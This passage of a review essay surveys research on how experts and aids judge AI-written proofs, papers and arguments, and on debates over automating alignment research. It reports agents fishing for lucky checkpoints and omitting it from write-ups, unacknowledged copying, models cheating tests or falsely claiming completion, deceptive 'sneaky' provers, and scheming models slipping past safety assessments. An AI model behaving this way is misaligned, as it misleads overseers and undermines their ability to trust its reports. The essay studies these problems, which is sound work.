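Proof checkers have since removed much of this problem for results written in a formal language. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 formally stated conjectures, most about sequences of whole numbers, and the models resolved 147 with a budget of $50 each. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 conjectures and reached the spending limit on the other 66 without a verified submission. When only verified results count, specialists don't have to find the flaw in a persuasive but failed proof.

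Specialists still have to check proofs themselves, as Feldman and Karbasi did, when mathematics is published without a formal version. This includes most of the papers in OpenAI's October release.

### Papers written by AI agents

No proof checker can decide whether an experiment supports a paper's conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers, and were therefore unusually well qualified to judge the agent's work,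 then graded its papers as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal workings to detect the change, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and "proof by example". In the paper on personas, David Africa objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and that one of its measures might be circular.

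Nguyen and Africa made these objections without repeating any experiments, because they could see from the papers that the evidence was too weak for the conclusions. But they had also spent months on the same questions, which few reviewers would have done, so they knew what other approaches existed and which choices needed justification.

The agent's AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. Its own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, though it was usually milder than the experts. The program's reviews mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agent treated them as about equally important, mostly responding by adding caveats. The experts seem to have been better at recognising which faults mattered most.

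These two rejections are weak evidence about how well experts resist good presentation, because the papers were badly presented. Africa described the one on personas as "dense and heavily hedged", and Nguyen could not separate what was important from the noise. A paper with the same flaws but clearer and more confident writing might have done better. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Since both papers were poor, the study does not show how often such reviewers would accept a good one.

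Reviewing in this much depth takes days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Ordinary conference reviewers have a few hours at most, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Whether a paper convinces expert reviewers can therefore depend a good deal on who is assigned to it.

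Reading a paper closely also cannot reveal what its author left out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, try to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The reviewers compared the results with those of a recent method that human researchers had invented and the models had never seen.

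Both models made little progress and then repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned these runs only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the results, while Sol left its repeated runs out of its write-up.

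The write-ups also described the new methods at length without saying clearly that these barely helped or already existed. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a fact-checker could have confirmed each sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. The reviewers found the problems by checking every result and reading transcripts of the models' work. With generous scoring, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after the reviewers excluded improvements that didn't count and allowed for slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

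Owen and Bye do not report how long the checking took, but they conclude that people would have to check all of an AI's research this carefully, which reduces the benefit of using it. They also describe a test of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method. The model built its solution on a partial copy of that method without acknowledging the copying. The reviewers could tell because it had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation.

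A larger test suggests that such gaps between papers and the work behind them are common. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote follow-ups to papers by scientists with ties to American national laboratories. The agents readily produced work that looked like a follow-up paper, but none of it met the scientists' standards. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that only 21 of 135 submissions passed a check on research integrity, including whether the reported numbers matched recorded outputs and whether the method matched the code.

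An AI judge graded the papers using criteria that scientists had verified, and one mismatch was enough to fail a paper. The 114 failures were therefore not all serious, and some may be the judge's mistakes. But the judge had the full working files, and a specialist with only the finished paper could not have made the same comparison.

### Philosophy and moral judgment

Philosophers often have no experiment or proof to settle a disagreement. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested whether specialists could at least recognise a philosopher's own work. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, who was known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions and collected four answers per question from the model, without selecting the best ones. Participants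 tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did hardly better than chance.

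The experts' knowledge clearly helped, because they could compare each answer with what they remembered of Dennett's views and style. But the experiment tested whether participants could identify Dennett's answers, not whether they could recognise correct answers or good philosophy. Dennett may have been wrong about consciousness, and an expert who mistook the model's answer for his did not necessarily choose a worse one.

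People can also prefer an AI's moral advice when no one knows whether it is right. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Ordinary American readers, rather than ethicists, rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The researchers had no list of right answers, so the correctness ratings measured only how correct the advice seemed to these readers.

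Researchers can still test such judgments for consistency. If a judgment changes because of something everyone agrees is irrelevant, it cannot be right both times. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers this way. Some questions were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path.

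The order in which people saw such cases was arbitrary, but it affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. Philosophers who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. They were then also more likely to reject the doctrine of double effect, the general principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect.

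In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would eliminate the effect. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. They asked half the participants to think of arguments for and against their first reaction and to consider other ways of describing the case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

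The second study also tested the effect of wording. In one case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, and that the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Others read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die. In earlier research, people tended to prefer the certain option when the description was about saving lives, and the gamble when it was about deaths.

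Philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. The effects were no smaller among participants who had time to reflect, already knew the problems, said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or considered themselves experts on these questions. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

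These experiments tested quick reactions to short cases. Philosophers writing about a problem spend months on it and hear objections from colleagues, which may correct errors that a 15-second delay does not. But the results make it hard to argue that training alone gives philosophers dependable intuitions, and a reviewer relies on the same kind of intuition when finding an argument's starting assumption plausible.

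### What experts have to check against

Specialists can use their knowledge of the field to catch mistakes about what is already known, even if nobody has tested the idea. For example, they can notice that a supposedly new method already exists or that a dataset doesn't exist. But this knowledge doesn't help much with predicting whether a new idea will succeed, as the specialists who read the proposals in Si and colleagues' study found.

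Experts lose other advantages when they can't see the underlying records. Even the best specialist could not have learned from Sol's write-up that Sol had repeated its training runs. The reviewers needed the transcripts, and reading transcripts probably requires patience more than exceptional expertise. In mathematics, the proof is the record, so Feldman and Karbasi could eventually be sure that two convincing proofs were wrong.

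Recognizing that evidence does not support a conclusion may depend less on such records. Nguyen needed only the agent's paper to identify the "huge leap." Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite Deanna Kuhn (1991), who found that philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Training in argument may therefore help even on questions without known answers.

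This skill may not carry over from one kind of problem to another, however. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite another study in which undergraduates who took a 40-hour course in formal logic did no better afterward on the card puzzle described earlier. Nguyen's skill may also have depended on months of work on the question, since someone who knows what an agent could have tried next can more easily see that it stopped too early.

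Experts also need to find out when they are wrong, or they cannot learn how far to trust their own judgment. AI researchers eventually see whether a method works, and mathematicians can point to the faulty step in a proof. A philosopher may never discover that their view of the trolley problem is mistaken, and a reviewer who wrongly accepts an argument that an AI's aims are safe may learn of the error too late. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed feedback to become warier of a bad adviser, and professional training does not replace that feedback.

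## What helps a judge weigh the evidence rather than the presentation?

Expertise alone doesn't stop people from accepting convincing mistakes, so researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers. Any of these aids can lead people to accept fewer false claims just by making them more suspicious, but suspicious people also reject more true claims. A good aid has to widen the gap between how often people accept true claims and how often they accept false ones, and many experiments measured only one of these rates.

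### A second model that points out flaws

In critique assistance, a model reads an answer and lists possible flaws, and a person decides which are real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Reviewers had to find as many flaws as they could. Some also saw up to eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

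The writers of some summaries deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Reviewers found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged a similar share of the criticisms of these summaries to be valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it. But reviewers made more criticisms with help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

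Reviewers with help were also harsher. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of these summaries may have deserved the lower ratings, but reviewers may also have believed misleading criticisms of good ones. The results for planted flaws show that help made reviewers less likely to accept flawed summaries, but they don't measure how often reviewers marked down good ones unfairly.

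In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review computer programs. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Human reviewers typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of these bugs than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people made fewer comments.

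CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms than people did, including nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, their reviews were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than reviews by people working alone.

In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without criticisms, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and its criticisms may have persuaded some raters to mark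 those answers down.

A critic also has to explain the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could recognise some bad answers but not explain what was wrong with them, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates had the same difficulty.

### Evidence without a verdict

Newer work suggests that reviewers do better when the assistant shows them evidence and lets them draw the conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of its work or none of it. Everyone could also do their own research online.

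The main comparison used the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least sure. Its verdict was right for only about 60% of them.

| What people saw | People's accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | People's accuracy when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
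| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Without assistance, people reached the same conclusion as the assistant about 71% of the time when it was right and 38% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 33 points. With the quotes, the figures were 79% and 36%, a gap of 43 points. The rise from 71% to 79% was statistically significant, but the drop from 38% to 36% could be due to chance.

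The assistant's reasoning and verdict made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Marusich and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added explanations to predictions.

The two opposing cases resembled a one-round debate, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored them. Debate worked better in most earlier experiments, where the judges could not look anything up. People who can search for evidence may need debaters' arguments less.

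Quotes no longer made a detectable difference once people had gained experience. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%. Seeing the assistant's full output with its confidence made people less accurate than working alone. An aid that helps beginners may therefore hinder people who have learned to do the job.

Jain and colleagues also tested a method that used the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen the quotes. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. It worked because the assistant was usually less confident when it was wrong. The researchers could confirm this only because they had reliable answers to check against.

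### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train the model that writes the answer to make its work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to primary-school mathematics problems. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them.

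Their alternative is a *prover-verifier game*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. Training repeats these steps:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, training rewards solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it rewards solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
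3. The researchers add both kinds of solution to the verifier's training material, so it learns to catch the tricks that have just worked.

The game is designed to produce two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from an equally capable prover that is trying to deceive it. Together, these would mean *t* = 1 and *f* = 0 in the earlier notation for Bayes' rule, which real models can only approximate.

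The sneaky solutions became much subtler during training. An early one about a lemonade sale includes speculation about whether the seller's relatives had applied pressure. A later one about the cost of paint is sensible except that it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the customers buy four gallons of paint when they need only three.

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution. Half the solutions were right and half were wrong. With this mix,

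$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(t-f)$$

so people can become more accurate only if their truth advantage, *t* − *f*, grows.

People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as those from before any of this training, although the trained model solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*.

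People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The ten people in this pilot study saw solutions in order from earlier to later rounds over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If it holds up, the same training makes a helpful model easier to check and a deceptive one harder to catch. A reader who sees only a clear solution cannot tell which model wrote it.

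The pilot also included models that had been rewarded only for convincing the verifier, as in ordinary training on approval. The verifier kept learning from these models' mistakes, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. The choice of verifier also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power.

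Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes such a system, in which a "translator" model rewrites a finished solution so that a verifier can check it. Training improves the writing without reducing accuracy. The paper leaves a study with human readers to future work, so the evidence that people benefit from such training still comes from quick checks of school mathematics.

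### Saying how sure the model is

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which readers usually don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with readers' confidence in the answers. In their two main experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from three models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

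The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers' confidence scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers.

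Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them spot mistakes. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Readers were most confident after the long explanations and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Their AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

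Readers trusted answers least when the explanation began with "I am not sure", more when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most when it began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording happened to match the model's actual confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, readers' own answers did not become more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A reader can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. This matters less for a reviewer who only has to decide whether to accept a claim.

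Showing people an AI system's confidence in its verdict can backfire. When Jain and colleagues showed people only the assistant's verdict and confidence, people did worse than without help on the sentences the assistant got wrong, even though its confidence in those verdicts never exceeded 62%. But Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which information about a prediction's uncertainty improved people's decisions.

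Any such statement of confidence has to reflect the model's actual chance of being right. In the paid quiz described earlier, persuaders who used more emphatic words were more successful, so training on human approval could easily teach a model to use confident wording even when its answer is uncertain.

### Changing how people review

Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think a question through instead of accepting advice. According to Jain and colleagues, studies by Buçinca and others (2021) and Vasconcelos and others (2023) found that such measures can reduce over-reliance on AI.

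But people can give up an answer they have committed to. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered every question beforehand, yet the model persuaded most of them to abandon right answers. Answering first greatly helped the AI judge in Zhou's mathematics experiment, but that judge could already solve most of the problems.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied questions that were too hard for most people. Each of 192 participants answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then discussed each question with GPT-3.5 and could change their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model got three of each participant's four questions right.

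People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model every time. Based on the published counts, they answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model's direct answer was right and 38% of the time when it was wrong, so they accepted roughly 62% of its wrong answers. People were right in 72 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from information it gave.

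Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more cautious about following the model and more accurate when it was wrong. However, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, versus 69% for the other half), and their calibration was slightly worse.

All participants in the same study received checklist-like advice on questioning the model, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each answer separately. Since everyone received it, its effect is unknown, but participants were still less accurate than the model. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave some people structured guidance for checking GPT-4's answers online, but it had no overall benefit. After doing their research, people with and without the guidance were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

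Recchia and colleagues also told half of the participants in the first study about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. The incentive was strange, though, because participants would earn it if another copy of the model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating how they asked questions. Nobody earned it. Paying people for correct judgments might work better. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment earned more for being right, and the trained models still misled them, but the experiment had no unpaid group for comparison.

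There is little direct evidence on whether giving people more time helps. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers missed many bugs despite spending 50 minutes on each program, and a short delay did not help the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study. Marusich and colleagues found that people took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations, without becoming more accurate. These experiments did not test whether several more hours with a long argument would help.

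### Labels and warnings

A label saying that an AI wrote a text does not show which of its claims are true. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which all participants read the same message opposing their views on a policy. Participants were more open to the message when the researchers attributed it to an AI, which participants considered better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Tormala points out that the research did not consider whether the messages were accurate, so such a label could also help misinformation spread.

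Marusich and colleagues report that other studies found disclosing AI authorship reduced trust. Whether a label raises or lowers trust, it mainly changes how readily people accept a text, as the believability of a conclusion did in the experiments on belief bias. A label that makes people warier therefore also leads them to reject some true claims.

Warnings that a model may be wrong have had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bo and others in which a permanent disclaimer tended to make people's reliance on a model more appropriate, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, people still relied too much on the assistant's verdicts despite several warnings that its summary and evidence could be misleading. A general warning doesn't identify the mistake, and most judges in the detective experiment did not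 notice which side's speeches had been manipulated.

### Which aids need a known answer?

Some of these aids work only if somebody knows the right answer to at least some questions. Others can be used on any question.

| Aid | Where a known answer comes in |
|---|---|
| Prover-verifier training | Sorting right solutions from wrong ones during training |
| Stated confidence | Checking that the model is right as often as it claims |
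| Payment for correct judgments | Deciding whom to pay |
| Feedback on an adviser's record | Telling people when the adviser was wrong |
| Critics trained on planted flaws | Someone has to know where the flaw is, but not the answer to the original question |
| Search results and quotes | Not needed |
| Arguments for both answers | Not needed |
| Answering first | Not needed, but the judge has to be able to work out the answer |
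| Voting among judges | Not needed, but most judges have to be right |
| Checklists, more time, labels and warnings | Not needed |

Researchers still needed known answers to test whether any of these aids improved judgment. Among the aids that people can use without a known answer, showing search results and quotes has the best evidence here. That evidence covers only factual claims that someone had written about online, and the benefit lasted only until people became more skilled.

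Even when nobody knows whether an argument's conclusion is true, a person can damage the argument on purpose and see whether reviewers or critics notice. But this tests only flaws that people think of planting. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs their programmers inserted were quite different from the ones models produce on their own.

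## What follows for alignment claims that can be judged only by argument?

Nobody has yet measured how often reviewers correctly judge the aims of an AI more capable than they are, because there are no known answers to check their judgments against. Researchers must extrapolate from experiments on other questions, and they disagree about how worried to be. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people and AI systems could do alignment research in good faith and still convince themselves that a dangerous model is safe. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously but sees a real chance of avoiding it by first automating the research that people can check.

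### The pessimistic argument

In the plan described earlier, AI agents increasingly help to estimate the chance that the next model is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an *overall safety assessment* and argue that it could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work:

1. Some of the tasks behind the assessment have no clear test of success.
2. People judge the results of these tasks in systematically flawed ways.
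3. Training on human approval concentrates the agents' mistakes where reviewers miss them.
4. If reviewers accept a false assurance, the developer may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

The argument concerns tasks that lack a clear test and that people also judge badly. Lacking a clear test does not by itself make a task hard to judge, since most people can tell whether a photo contains a bus but would struggle to write down a rule for it. One task that people judge badly is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's aims. Another is combining many results that share assumptions. Suppose dozens of papers rely on the assumption that a model cannot deliberately influence its own training (gradient hacking). If the next model learns to do this, all those papers become unreliable at once. Reviewers could read only a few key papers to simplify the problem,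 but if an AI picks the papers, they have to trust its selection.

Some important claims can't be tested, because nobody can safely give a model real power just to see what it does. But this applies to only part of alignment research, and that part can shrink. Carlsmith points out that researchers can now run experiments on some ideas about deceptive models that they could once only discuss.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate flawed expert judgment with the ether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. In more recent experiments, philosophers' answers to two moral problems changed with the order of the problems, and specialists' ratings of AI-written research ideas were practically unrelated to how well the finished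 projects turned out. Flawed judgment can still be useful, though. One expert could tell from an AI agent's paper alone that its conclusion went far beyond its evidence. The experiments support the claim that reviewers make systematic mistakes, but they do not show that reviewers do no better than chance on questions that have no test.

The evidence is stronger that training makes mistakes harder to notice. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Zhou, judges accepted many more wrong answers from models trained for approval. Nothing in the training for Wen and colleagues' reading experiment could identify the right answer. That flaw matters less here, because training a model to argue about another AI's aims would have it too. Adding a critic kept training from going wrong in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, but the judge could solve most of those problems without help.

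Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. None of the experiments described so far measured whether reviewers miss unfamiliar mistakes more often than familiar ones. Many current mistakes are crude. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of cases. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can catch many of these mistakes fairly easily, but subtle ones may remain if developers train away the obvious ones.

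In most fields, a later failure exposes a mistake that reviewers missed. If a bad idea ruins a training run, the developer loses money and tries again. If a safety assessment is wrong, the developer might not get a second attempt. The assessment most needs to rule out a model that behaves well until it has enough power to get its way. Such a model would give no warning, even if other dangerous models would probably misbehave in small ways first or state bad intentions openly in their reasoning, as today's models often do.

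The risk also adds up if each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If reviewers had a 2% chance of wrongly approving each new model, and these mistakes were independent, they would have an 18% chance of wrongly approving at least one model over ten generations. That model would then help to assess its successor.

The argument shows how a convincing but false assessment could arise, but not how likely this is, which depends on how much more often reviewers accept true assurances than false ones.

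### Starting with the research people can check

Carlsmith's plan first aims for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), the alignment researcher Jan Leike's term for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This is a more modest goal than supervising a superintelligence, because people would only have to evaluate work of the standard they already produce and review. Much of that work is experimental, such as testing whether auditors can find a hidden aim in a model, and people have a good record of evaluating experiments.

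Once AI systems can do this work quickly and in large amounts, researchers can use them to improve the methods needed for conceptual questions. For example, they could compare many versions of debate, or develop tools for reading a model's internal workings.

Researchers could also study how a model's behaviour carries over from questions people can check to ones they cannot. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on level 2 would also do well on level 3. This evidence would raise *p*, the prior probability in Bayes' rule that the model's claim is true before anyone reads the argument for it, but it would not make anyone better at judging a level 3 answer.

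Bowkis and colleagues reply that people cannot measure how well an ability carries over to a task they cannot evaluate. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests may learn only what those tests measure. Carlsmith also warns that the physics method fails if the model is scheming, because the model could deliberately do well on the problems people can check.

Carlsmith accepts that some conceptual judgment would remain, since somebody has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of how risky the first automated researcher is. He hopes people can make this judgment without much help from AI. That would be an improvement, because they would be judging a weaker model at a time when a mistake would probably do less damage.

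A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that experimental science also needs a good deal of conceptual thinking. The commenter had found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. The commenter thinks the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells. If so, repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, and somebody would still have to realise that they measure different things.

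Carlsmith replied that research is conceptual, in the essay's sense, only if people cannot evaluate it with experiments or formal methods, no matter how much thought went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions. Once somebody suggests that the chemical drifts away, an experiment can probably test that too.

This answers the objection about what people can check, but an automated researcher might never make the suggestion. In *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth takes a more extreme view and assumes by default that experimental machine-learning papers don't measure what their authors think they measure. That is a rule of thumb, not a measured error rate. But if it is even partly right, automated experiments could produce many reliable numbers that people misinterpret.

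Other fields share some of these difficulties. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* argues that safety research is not drastically different from other research, despite the worry that it is harder to verify and depends more on conceptual breakthroughs. Carlsmith finds such comparisons somewhat reassuring, because companies that want AI to do biology or computer science will also need to evaluate its work. But they might solve this problem too late to help with alignment, where mistakes may be harder to recover from than a failed biology experiment usually is.

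### Automated research with measurable success

The first step of Carlsmith's plan has already had some success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, used them to train a small model, and checked its scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

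The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

If a model goes from 60% to 90%, it has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares closed on each benchmark and takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This makes it harder to win by exploiting one badly designed benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general tasks.

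For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The researchers used this hidden benchmark to choose which methods to study further, so the simulated conversations, which they did not use for selection, are a better test. The chosen methods reduced bad behaviour in almost all of these comparisons. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

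Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The setup favoured the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

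Benchmarks determined the agents' scores, so the agents could not earn a higher score by describing a weak method well. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning as one reason for choosing tasks scored this way. But people had to decide beforehand that the benchmarks measured the right things. The deception tests check whether a model under pressure will state something it knows to be false. Somebody still has to judge whether a model that does this less often would remain honest if it had real power.

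### Is it easier to judge an argument than to produce one?

Plans to automate alignment research rely partly on the idea that people can recognise good work they could not have produced. For some problems they clearly can. If somebody found the divisors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number described earlier, a computer could check them almost instantly by multiplication. Carlsmith gives a further reason for optimism, which is that anyone who believes human researchers could eventually solve the alignment problem by themselves must also believe that people would recognise a solution.

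Carlsmith acknowledges that this conclusion is weaker for work by AI systems, because people usually have good reason to think their human colleagues are trying to get things right. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that people spent about a decade arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, although both were honest and human.

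The RSA-2048 example also shows why safety claims are hard to judge. One division is enough to check a claim that a particular number divides RSA-2048, but there may be no quick way to check a claim that no number in a huge range does. Assurances of safety are usually like the second claim. A single demonstration can show that a model will lie in some situation, but no demonstration can show that no such situation exists.

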